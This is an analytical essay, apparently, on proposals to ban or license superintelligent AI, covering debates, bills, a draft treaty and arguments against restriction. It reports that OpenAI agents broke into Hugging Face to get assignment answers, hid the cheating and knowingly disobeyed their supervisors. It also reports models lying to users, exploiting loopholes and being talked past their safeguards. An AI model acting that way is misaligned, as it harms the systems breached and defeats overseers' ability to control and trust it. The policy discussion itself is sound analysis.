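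Much then depends on whether people would have warning of a dangerous system. Tegmark's opponent, Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, pointed out that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and that none of these loops ran out of control. He also thinks forecasters forget how well societies adapt. Tegmark answered that people set the pace of all those loops, and that a loop without them could run more like a nuclear chain reaction.

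The breach of Hugging Face offers evidence for both sides, because it was a serious failure but one that people survived and could study. Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems whose failures people could not recover from, and nobody can test that prediction safely.

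### No known method of control

Scher and colleagues argue that companies are failing at much easier versions of alignment, the task of making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend. In 2025, users could still talk models into producing material that developers had tried to block, and models exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users despite efforts to stop them. The following summer, more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to an assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors' instructions.

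In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, Miotti calls superintelligence the ultimate "principal-agent problem," the economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests and not their own. A nuclear weapon has no objectives, so military planners have only had to worry about the people in charge of it. Miotti sees no technical solution for superintelligence in sight and thinks research into control is falling further behind.

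One much-discussed approach, scalable oversight, uses weaker but trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones, in a chain that ends with people. Tegmark told Ball that he and three graduate students had tried to calculate how often it would fail, and that in their most optimistic scenario it failed 92% of the time. That figure is an estimate for one method under one group's assumptions, not a probability of human extinction. Tegmark challenged anyone with a better method to publish it so that others could look for flaws.

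AI companies hope instead that AI systems will do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues think this might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it. The researchers are also sceptical of relying on better defences, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may stay much cheaper to launch than to stop.

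None of this proves that control is impossible, and the draft treaty assumes that people will manage it one day. The case for a ban requires only that nobody can currently show that the risk is small. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are opinions about something that has never happened. But a nuclear regulator would not license a reactor if a third of the engineers thought it had a one-in-ten chance of destroying the country, even if they could not prove it.

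### What the advocates would leave alone

Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* describes AI in general as vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. Tegmark is enthusiastic about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and about self-driving cars, which he thinks could soon save more than a million lives a year. He wants companies to race each other to build tools like these. He thinks politicians wrongly see a single choice between more AI and less.

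Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, objects that a ban could block systems that might protect humanity. An AI able to design a deadly virus might also design a universal vaccine, and other systems might help against asteroids, famine or climate change. This is a good objection to a ban on advanced AI as a whole. It works against a ban on superintelligence alone only if designing the vaccine would take a superintelligence rather than a specialised tool like AlphaFold, and nobody knows whether it would.

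The line between tools and superintelligence is also less clear in practice than Tegmark suggests. The most widely used AI systems are general-purpose models, and developers improve their medical knowledge in much the same way as their ability to write software. The draft treaty would permit existing models and make exceptions for specialised ones, but it would stop general-purpose models from improving much. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up beneficial uses of AI.

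### The Statement on Superintelligence

More than 70,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. The early signatories included five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, among the signatories.

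They signed for different reasons. Tegmark, who spoke to many of them, said that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, regarded loss of control as a threat to national security. Bannon and Sanders worried that workers would end up living on handouts, and religious leaders thought the project was an affront to human dignity. Ball saw this mix of motives as a weakness, because an agency that answered to such a coalition might start by asking whether a model could take over the world and end up blocking the model because it would eliminate jobs.

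The public seems to favour a ban, though by a smaller margin than its advocates sometimes imply. Thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the institute's own polling found 64% agreement with the Statement's position and 5% support for the status quo. Tegmark told Ball that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. If he meant the same poll, he was counting everyone who didn't back the status quo, including nearly a third who hadn't endorsed a ban either.

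The institute did not try to write a law. Tegmark said it left the wording vague on purpose, because broad agreement that something should be illegal usually comes before the legal detail. That is a fair account of the history, but it postpones the hardest work, which is settling that detail. ControlAI and several legislators have since taken this up.

### ControlAI and the British bill

ControlAI has sent congressional offices in both parties a draft bill that would forbid superintelligence and let other AI development continue. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, is among the politicians who have supported the group's campaigning in Britain. Miotti wants any country that adopts a ban to also adopt a policy of preventing superintelligence everywhere, starting with agreements between pairs of countries.

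He says the slower pace that Amodei, Altman and Musk called for in September 2026 would do "nothing" to reduce the threat of extinction. This goes too far, because if alignment is a research problem, more time to work on it should help. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they worry that it might not be long enough.

On 8 September Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced what Miotti calls the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence. Sanders and Casar had announced theirs five days earlier but had not yet introduced it. Sobel's bill, which has support from several parties, would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to lead efforts towards an international ban. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law unless the government backs them. Britain does not have the largest AI developers,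 so the requirement to pursue an international ban probably matters more than the domestic ban.

### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is the most detailed plan for a worldwide ban. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The newer draft would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council that other powerful states could join later. Scher and colleagues insist on worldwide coverage because they estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

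Training would be banned above 10²⁴ operations and would need official approval from 10²² upwards. Enforcing these limits depends on knowing where the world's AI chips are. Governments would find existing chips, track new ones and inspect any large group of them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would take about four years to reach the banned level. The scheme assumes that inspectors can verify compliance, which arms controllers have managed for some weapons but not for others.

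Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Historically, the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, so a training run just under 10²² operations, which nobody would be monitoring, could then match one of 10²⁴ today. Single discoveries can also produce sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

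The treaty would therefore forbid some research as well. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They think this ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is the most troubling part of the plan, because a state could easily abuse the power to monitor scientists and decide which computer science they may study. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse because, without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology ever made.

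The halt might last for decades. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had succeeded for years and agreed on which methods work, strong controls on misuse were in place, and a cautious, internationally monitored project existed to build superintelligence. Countries that broke the rules or refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. If those failed, other states could "disrupt" their work by unspecified means, following the precedent of earlier interventions against weapons programmes. Disrupting another country's data centre would risk war, so a government would have to fear superintelligence a great deal to do it.

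Delay may already have made the plan harder to carry out. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before anyone trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research, because after that point governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Given the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, a treaty signed now would probably have to control more of the ordinary use of AI than their plan does, even though the speed-up doesn't mean that models can do the research alone.

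### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The two main prohibitions in the bill from Sanders and Casar, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, cover superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, there are six such traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly speed up AI research and the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and self-modification. Under the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits, and a company that used such a system only internally would still count as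 deploying it.

The bill would also pause other advanced AI above 10²⁵ operations. After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work and get its approval before release. The department, assisted by a board of scientific advisers, would monitor frontier systems throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. The bill is meant to catch the predecessors of superintelligence partly because it is not obvious how officials would destroy a system that, by definition, might be able to overthrow the government.

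People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the existing punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Criminal liability covers reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

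Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, wrote in support of the bill that the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Others who worry about AI thought the bill went too far. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted something more measured. Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and would consider a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban adopted by the United States alone.

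Marcus, a cognitive scientist and veteran critic of the AI industry, has a point about the ban's permanence. The Statement and the draft treaty both say what would end their bans, but the bill's ban on superintelligence has no such condition. Congress could still repeal it, but someone who had solved alignment would have to win votes as well as the scientific argument. His other complaint is weaker because the bill, although it would bind American companies first, would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop superintelligence abroad.

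The bill would need Trump's signature unless Congress overrode him. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. By November Casar was also talking about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans.

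### Whether a law can define its target

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. His best evidence is a press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, in which the bill's sponsors warn that models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits. Schlangen acknowledges that people could argue over whether AI "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers AI that automates any amount of it. He adds that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

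He seems to be right about what the bill covers. The trait of deceiving humans might by itself cover most chatbots, since current models sometimes deceive people. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and that is true of a model that only predicts how proteins fold. But his statement is much harder to reconcile with a ban on possessing any system that shows one of the six traits. Officials could supervise the removal of a forbidden ability, but a model's ability to do AI research comes largely from its general skill at programming and reasoning, and a company could not easily remove the first while keeping the second.

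A ban that covered superintelligence but none of its precursors would have the opposite fault. Sam Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objects that no technical, scientific or legal definition can tell us when a model has crossed the line. Several definitions exist, but they disagree. Ball described a system that he expected to exist by about 2030 and did not think would be especially dangerous. It would have largely solved mathematics, advanced several sciences, sped up AI research, and become better than any person at programming and legal reasoning. Whether a ban would cover this system depends on how the ban defines superintelligence.

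| Definition | What counts as superintelligence | Would Ball's system count? |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks | No, if people are still better at some |
| Future of Life Institute | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Probably not |
| Miotti | Fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control | Only if people could not control it |
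| Sanders and Casar's early summary | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so | Yes |
| Their bill as introduced | AI that exceeds people across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | It depends on how officials count domains |

Another Senate bill, S. 2938, adds long-term autonomous operation to its definition, according to CongressDocket's summary. Tegmark has tried to make such terms measurable. He, Dan Hendrycks and others devised a test of human-level general intelligence, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. But the test's scale ends at human level, so it can't be used to locate a threshold above that.

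Advocates of a ban reasonably answer that a law can forbid the steps that lead to superintelligence without measuring superintelligence itself. The draft treaty defines those steps by computation, and the Sanders–Casar bill defines them by a system's traits. Both will cover some harmless systems, as any precaution does. But nearly all the traits in the bill are matters of degree, and it seldom sets a threshold. A better draft might, for example, forbid a model that can produce its own successor without human researchers, but allow one that helps researchers write code. It would have to specify a test, and companies would dispute the results, but a court could at least tell whether the bill was meant to forbid a given product.

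If the sponsors think today's models are already too dangerous, the list is deliberately broad, and Schlangen has identified the bill's purpose rather than a mistake. The bill would then do much more than ban superintelligence, and its sponsors should defend it on those terms.

### Who has to prove what

In the debate with Ball, Tegmark proposed an approach that wouldn't require lawmakers to define superintelligence. They would instead list the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. A company would then have to persuade independent experts with no financial stake that its system was safe enough. He compared this to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which doesn't need a separate law against every possible side effect because drug companies have to run trials and report what they find.

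Ball replied that this was now a licensing system rather than a ban, and Tegmark didn't really disagree. Ball's main objection was that regulators seldom ask anyone to prove a negative. Aircraft manufacturers can't prove that a plane will never crash, so they show that its turbine blades and other parts meet standards that engineers developed through long experience. A general-purpose AI has no comparable list of parts, and Ball feared that standards written without such experience would be burdensome and wrong. He said that even the FDA has kept medicine tied to an old assumption that a disease is much the same in everyone, which makes it hard to approve treatments tailored to one patient.

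Tegmark thought regulators could state the result they wanted and let companies work out how to achieve it. By his account, a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must first calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Engineers can make that calculation because they understand the physics and know how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have no similar knowledge, so for now Tegmark's approval system would presumably work as a ban on superintelligence, and he would be content with that. He would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Ball would put it on the regulator.

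Much of the disagreement between Ball and Tegmark comes from their estimates of the danger. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments did nothing. These are not quite the same event, but the estimates differ by a factor of about 9,000, and no existing evidence could reconcile them. Someone who shares Ball's estimate will want proof of danger before accepting the burdens of an approval system. If the risk is 10%, or even 1%, it makes more sense to ask the developer for proof of safety.

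Ball conceded more than his side of the motion required. He agreed that liability could not deal with the worst disasters. He said he would not worry about the result if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he wouldn't support such a law. He was open to requiring some guarantees from companies about how they test their models. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system would not overthrow the government.

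Ball suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it either if they had known about the harm. The breach of Hugging Face has since weakened Ball's argument. It happened during testing, before any decision about release, so good judgement about what to release would not have prevented it.

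The hardest of Ball's objections to answer is about how a ban could end. He argued that researchers cannot find out by theory alone whether superintelligence is safe, and would have to build at least large parts of it under tight restrictions. If the law lets only an approved group do this, that group has a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology, and Ball fears tyranny more than losing a race to China. Scher and colleagues would postpone the problem by having alignment researchers prove themselves on weaker systems first. But their conditions for lifting the halt include a single monitored project to build advanced AI, and the governments in charge of it would have the monopoly Ball fears.

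## The case against restricting AI development at all

Ball's fear of a state-backed monopoly counts against licences as well as bans, because both let officials decide who may build advanced AI. Most people who reject both policies still accept laws against harmful uses of AI, and many would make developers disclose more about their safety work. They object to a government deciding in advance which models may exist. Some of their reasons are hard to combine. One group thinks AI resembles earlier technologies, while another thinks it is so powerful that the United States can't risk slowing down.

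### Rules on uses

Use-based regulation covers what people do with AI and leaves the making of models alone. Its supporters think AI is more like electricity than nuclear power, because the same model can write an honest sales letter or a fraudulent one. Electricity can kill, but governments don't ration it according to what people might do with it. They set rules for wiring, appliances and workplaces, and prosecute anyone who uses it to commit murder. In the United States, by contrast, nobody may build or run a nuclear reactor without a federal licence, whatever the purpose, because the reactor itself is dangerous.

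The comparison isn't exact, since power stations need permits too, but it shows that the disagreement is about whether the danger comes from the customer or the model. Rules on use can deal with danger from the customer but mostly can't deal with danger from the model.

Much of the law on uses of AI already exists, including the statutes on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud that Executive Order 14409 cites in the Federal Register. Civil law also applies to AI companies. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.ai agreed to settle a wrongful-death suit brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot heavily before his suicide, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*. She did not need a special AI law to sue, although the settlement sets no precedent. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* adds that many agencies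 already have authority over AI in their own fields, so a single new "super-regulator" might duplicate or contradict their work.

Use-based rules can be burdensome, however, because far more people use AI than build it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators were seriously considering until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the ad.

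Their more serious objection is that some dangers arise while a developer is training a model. A model might learn to deceive people, and its users would be unlikely to notice the problem, let alone fix it. A rule that binds users does not help if the model is defrauding them. The breach of Hugging Face also happened before OpenAI had any customers for the models involved. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that even the British government's AI Security Institute was among the organisations that announced serious containment failures around the same time.

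Supporters of use-based rules could answer that testing a model is also a use of it. But American hacking law generally punishes people who break into computers knowingly, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant this to happen. Hugging Face might sue for negligence, but only after the damage was done.

Governments can also regulate at more than one stage. Carmakers must meet design standards, drivers need licences, and the police enforce speed limits. Having speed limits doesn't make brake standards redundant. The case for governing uses is a good reason to keep existing law and apply it to AI, but it doesn't show that rules on development are unnecessary.

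Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model or its uses. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. Such a law could deal with a stolen research secret or an employee who sabotages safety systems, neither of which depends on the properties of any one model. It would also avoid a weakness of compute thresholds, which can miss small but capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was small but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding because it did more of its computation while answering. The Frontier Act and Anthropic's framework already use spending thresholds alongside computation. But Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be, and a company-based law could require anything from a yearly report to a licence.

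### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to licensing for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that society should prepare to withstand harmful AI and recover from it, which they call resilience. They contrast this with nonproliferation, their term for any attempt to limit who can get powerful AI, including licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models.

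Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. The criminal might ask a model to summarise somebody's public profile and then to write a persuasive message. Neither request is malicious in itself, and neither shows whether the user is a marketer or a thief. A model that refused such requests would be useless to honest people. The defences that work best act after the message is written: email filters, browsers that block fake websites, and staff who can recognise phishing. To guard against biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly screen orders for dangerous materials, whether or not the buyer had help from AI.

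The 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* points out that criminals can ignore a licensing law, and that training gets cheaper until there are too many capable developers to police. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. The essay concludes that licensing would gain a few years at most. A 2026 piece by the same writers, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, estimates that the most capable models were by then at most a few months ahead of what the public could get.

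Licensing could also create new weaknesses. If thousands of products run on one approved model, a flaw in that model exposes all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A licensing law could leave AI in too few hands and still fail to stop it from spreading, if honest companies obeyed the law and criminals didn't. But the easier the law is to evade, the less it can concentrate the market, so the two objections can't both fully apply.

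Two historical examples partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Tools that find software flaws faster than any person have also been freely available for years, and they have helped defenders a lot because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. But neither example involved software that could act on its own.

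Resilience is hard to get governments to deliver. They have to pay for security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, and many agencies have to cooperate. The two researchers admit that the American government is bad at this, and that limits on access to advanced AI might help in the short run. A few months' delay is more valuable than the researchers sometimes allow if hospitals use the time to repair their software, but otherwise has little value.

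Their argument also depends on what kind of AI is coming. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues the wrong aims with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that its true probability might be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also expect companies to trust an AI with important work only after it has done well on minor tasks, which they think a dangerous system would fail.

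People detected the Hugging Face breach and recovered from it, as a believer in resilience would have predicted, but the agents acted before anyone had trusted them with important work.

Narayanan and Kapoor openly discuss what happens if they are wrong. Most of their proposals, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, would help whether or not they are right, and supporters of a ban could vote for them. But they also want to encourage competition and open-weight models, which they say could make a superintelligence harder to control. Licensing looks bad if AI is a normal technology, but they accept that nonproliferation might be necessary if it isn't.

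Their one argument that doesn't depend on forecasts is that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The principle is attractive, but people who fear extinction can appeal to it too, because they could reasonably reject a developer's belief that its experiment is safe enough to impose on everyone else.

### National interests and popular benefits

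Steven Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026) argues that a government that wanted to restrict AI development would probably be unable to sustain the policy. Koonin, a former under secretary for science in the US Department of Energy, does not object to domestic rules on how people use AI. But he thinks no government can hold back the development of AI worldwide, partly because inspectors could not verify compliance. The history of arms control helps to test that claim.

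Koonin's second reason is that countries break agreements when keeping them becomes expensive. He cites the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements, whose signatories repeatedly fell short. Cutting emissions costs particular industries money now, while the benefits arrive later and go to everyone. The temptation to cheat would be greater with AI, because a country that did so would gain military power as well as money. He adds that outsiders could see whether a democracy was complying, but an authoritarian state could cheat in secret, so a treaty might restrain only the countries that worried him least.

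The climate comparison doesn't fit loss of control. A country that burns coal keeps the profit and shares the damage with the rest of the world, whereas a country that built an uncontrollable superintelligence would be among the victims. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, whose accidents mostly hurt the people nearby. A government that expected to lose control would have selfish reasons to stop. Koonin's argument is much stronger for AI that a country can use against its enemies, such as a system for breaking into their computers. It is also strong if governments don't believe the warnings.

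Koonin's third reason is that too many people benefit from AI. Few voters feel the lack of nuclear weapons their country never built, but oncologists, farmers, teachers and programmers would oppose restraint on AI, and he thinks no administration could resist them for long. He says that Americans who oppose AI mostly object to its energy demand and to its use in areas such as hiring and policing. That may have been true in June, but by September a majority of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, which is an objection to development itself. Like other arguments from lost benefits, this one is weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone.

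Koonin proposes a more modest programme. Frontier developers would keep detailed records of what their models can do, how they performed in safety tests and what went wrong, and would give a government body confidential access to them. The state would spend more on defences and on interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model has learned and how it will behave. It would also try to keep the United States in the lead. It would seek narrow international agreements against, for example, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, AI that designs biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on nuclear command systems. He takes the screening of DNA orders as a model, because it targets an activity with few legitimate uses and can be partly verified.

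This programme includes some control over development. Koonin likes the idea, borrowed from bank supervision, that officials could require a company to deal with a problem before it became a crisis. If the problem were a dangerous model still in training, officials might order the company to stop training it. Koonin rejects requiring approval before release, but such an order might affect the company in much the same way.

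Koonin's colleagues at the Hoover Institution disagree about what realism requires. In a separate paper for Hoover, the historian Niall Ferguson called for the United States and China to move quickly to détente, built on AI arms control.

### Waiting for the problem to appear

Ball opposes regulation even though he puts the chance of some form of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", with the state responding after the public notices a problem.

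Ball's main reason is that early rules are hard to undo. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, he considers how future models might acquire new skills after release. Developers might give them a much longer working memory, which would require little change to today's safety methods. Or the models might keep altering their own parameters as they worked, so that a test passed in January could mean little by June. A law written for one kind of model might suit the other badly. Ball would bet his own money on a forecast he was 60% or 70% sure of, but he wants more confidence before imposing one on millions of people.

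He also worries that a new AI regulator set up to prevent pandemics could end up protecting professions. Once AI threatened the jobs of teachers, actors or therapists, their organisations would press any agency with power over AI to defend them. He thinks such pressure already explains laws in Nevada and Illinois that stop chatbots from providing mental-health services. Those laws have other explanations, including concern for patients.

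Ball's record is an example of reactive policy in practice. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made frontier developers take reasonable care to avoid catastrophes. A year later, impressed by what newer models could do, he supported the state's lighter disclosure law. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability, and Ball wrote in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that leaving the industry alone was "unlikely to work either". He still rejected licensing, on the grounds that it would concentrate too much power. By June, according to Barro's *AI Probably Won't Kill Everyone*, he was arguing for rules modelled on bank regulation. That month he also took a job at OpenAI, according to River Page's *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (2026). He therefore has a stake in the outcome,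 though he formed most of these views before he took the job.

A government that waits for evidence before regulating AI depends on AI companies, which hold most of it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that demanding too much proof before regulating can make that proof harder to gather. Ball largely accepts this, which is why he supports disclosure and whistleblower protection.

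Ball's argument is weaker for disasters that arrive without a smaller one first. He told Wiblin that catastrophic risks of low probability are probably the ones government is best placed to handle, because markets and insurers don't deal with them efficiently. Yet if government waits for a demonstrated problem before acting on these risks, it may act too late. *Radical Optionality* suggests that governments should prepare to regulate but not regulate yet. A state that had already hired experts and drafted emergency powers could respond to a warning in weeks instead of years. This seems to be the best version of Ball's position, although it still depends on there being a warning.

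### The race with China

The Trump administration objects to licensing mostly because it wants to protect American leadership in AI. Executive Order 14409 attributes that leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to get in the way of that leadership, Koonin recounts. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI".

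Under the final order's voluntary early-access scheme, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order sets no such tests for biological weapons or loss of control. Other parts amount to a small resilience programme, with a clearing house for software flaws and help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*.

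David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, praised the order because it "expressly forbids" a licensing regime. But the order provides only that nothing "in this section", the one on frontier models, authorises compulsory licensing, which leaves the government's other powers unchanged.

The administration used one of those powers ten days later. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, add that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release, and that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. The government had disclaimed licensing, but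 its controls still took two models off the market, without the published tests or deadlines that a licensing law could have included. The objection that licensing gives officials too much discretion therefore applies more strongly to this episode.

The argument from competition is that advanced AI brings military and economic power, and that American rules would give China the lead because China won't restrain itself. Koonin calls regulation that slows only the West "strategic abdication". *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but argues that their policies may still be right, because the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their weapons.

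Gilad Abiri's essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the claim that restraint loses the race, arguing that AI capabilities spread too quickly for a country to gain a lasting lead by dropping its safeguards. The length of the delay also matters. A test that holds up a release for 30 days has little effect on a country's lead if research continues, while a ban on training could eliminate it. National power may also depend less on who invents the best model than on how widely a country's firms adopt it, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued about earlier technologies. In that case, rules for a handful of frontier developers would do less damage than rules for every hospital and factory that uses AI, which weakens the case for regulating only uses.

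Some opponents of restriction rely on conflicting assumptions about how long a lead in AI lasts. If rivals can copy any advance within months, licensing can't contain AI for long, but racing can't secure much of an advantage either. A short lead might still be decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly and the leader pulled away. But the leader would then have the least time to make sure it could control the resulting AI, and if it lost control, it would not gain the advantage over China that it had raced for.

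The competitive argument is more convincing for AI that is powerful but still under control. Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If a country gets such a model a few months before its rivals, it can use that time to repair its own systems or attack theirs. That is a good reason to stay ahead, and also a reason to test models before release, because defenders need those months to make repairs.

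## Tobacco: what regulation and bans did to smoking

Cigarettes kill up to half of the people who keep smoking them, and almost every country still allows their sale. Tobacco is therefore a good test of the claim that governments can control a lethal product without outlawing it. Smoking has fallen a long way in countries that regulated it heavily, but governments took decades to adopt the rules, and millions of people died in the meantime. A few governments have tried banning cigarettes or alcohol outright, which provides some evidence about prohibition too.

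### The fall in smoking

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The next year 43% of American adults smoked. Hall and Doran (2016) put the share at 18% in *How Much Can the USA Reduce Health Care Costs by Reducing Smoking?*, and by 2022 it was below 12%, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In England it is now 10.3%, according to *New year, new smokefree future*, a press release from the charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH).

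Holford, Meza and colleagues (2014), in *Tobacco Control and the Reduction in Smoking-related Premature Deaths*, estimated how many American deaths this decline prevented between 1964 and 2012. They used national health surveys to reconstruct each generation's smoking history, including when people started and quit. They then constructed alternative histories in which tobacco control had never begun, and applied the death rates of smokers, former smokers and non-smokers to the actual and alternative histories. The difference was 8.0 million premature deaths, ranging from 7.4 to 8.3 million depending on the alternative history. The people who avoided an early death gained an average of 19.6 years of life.

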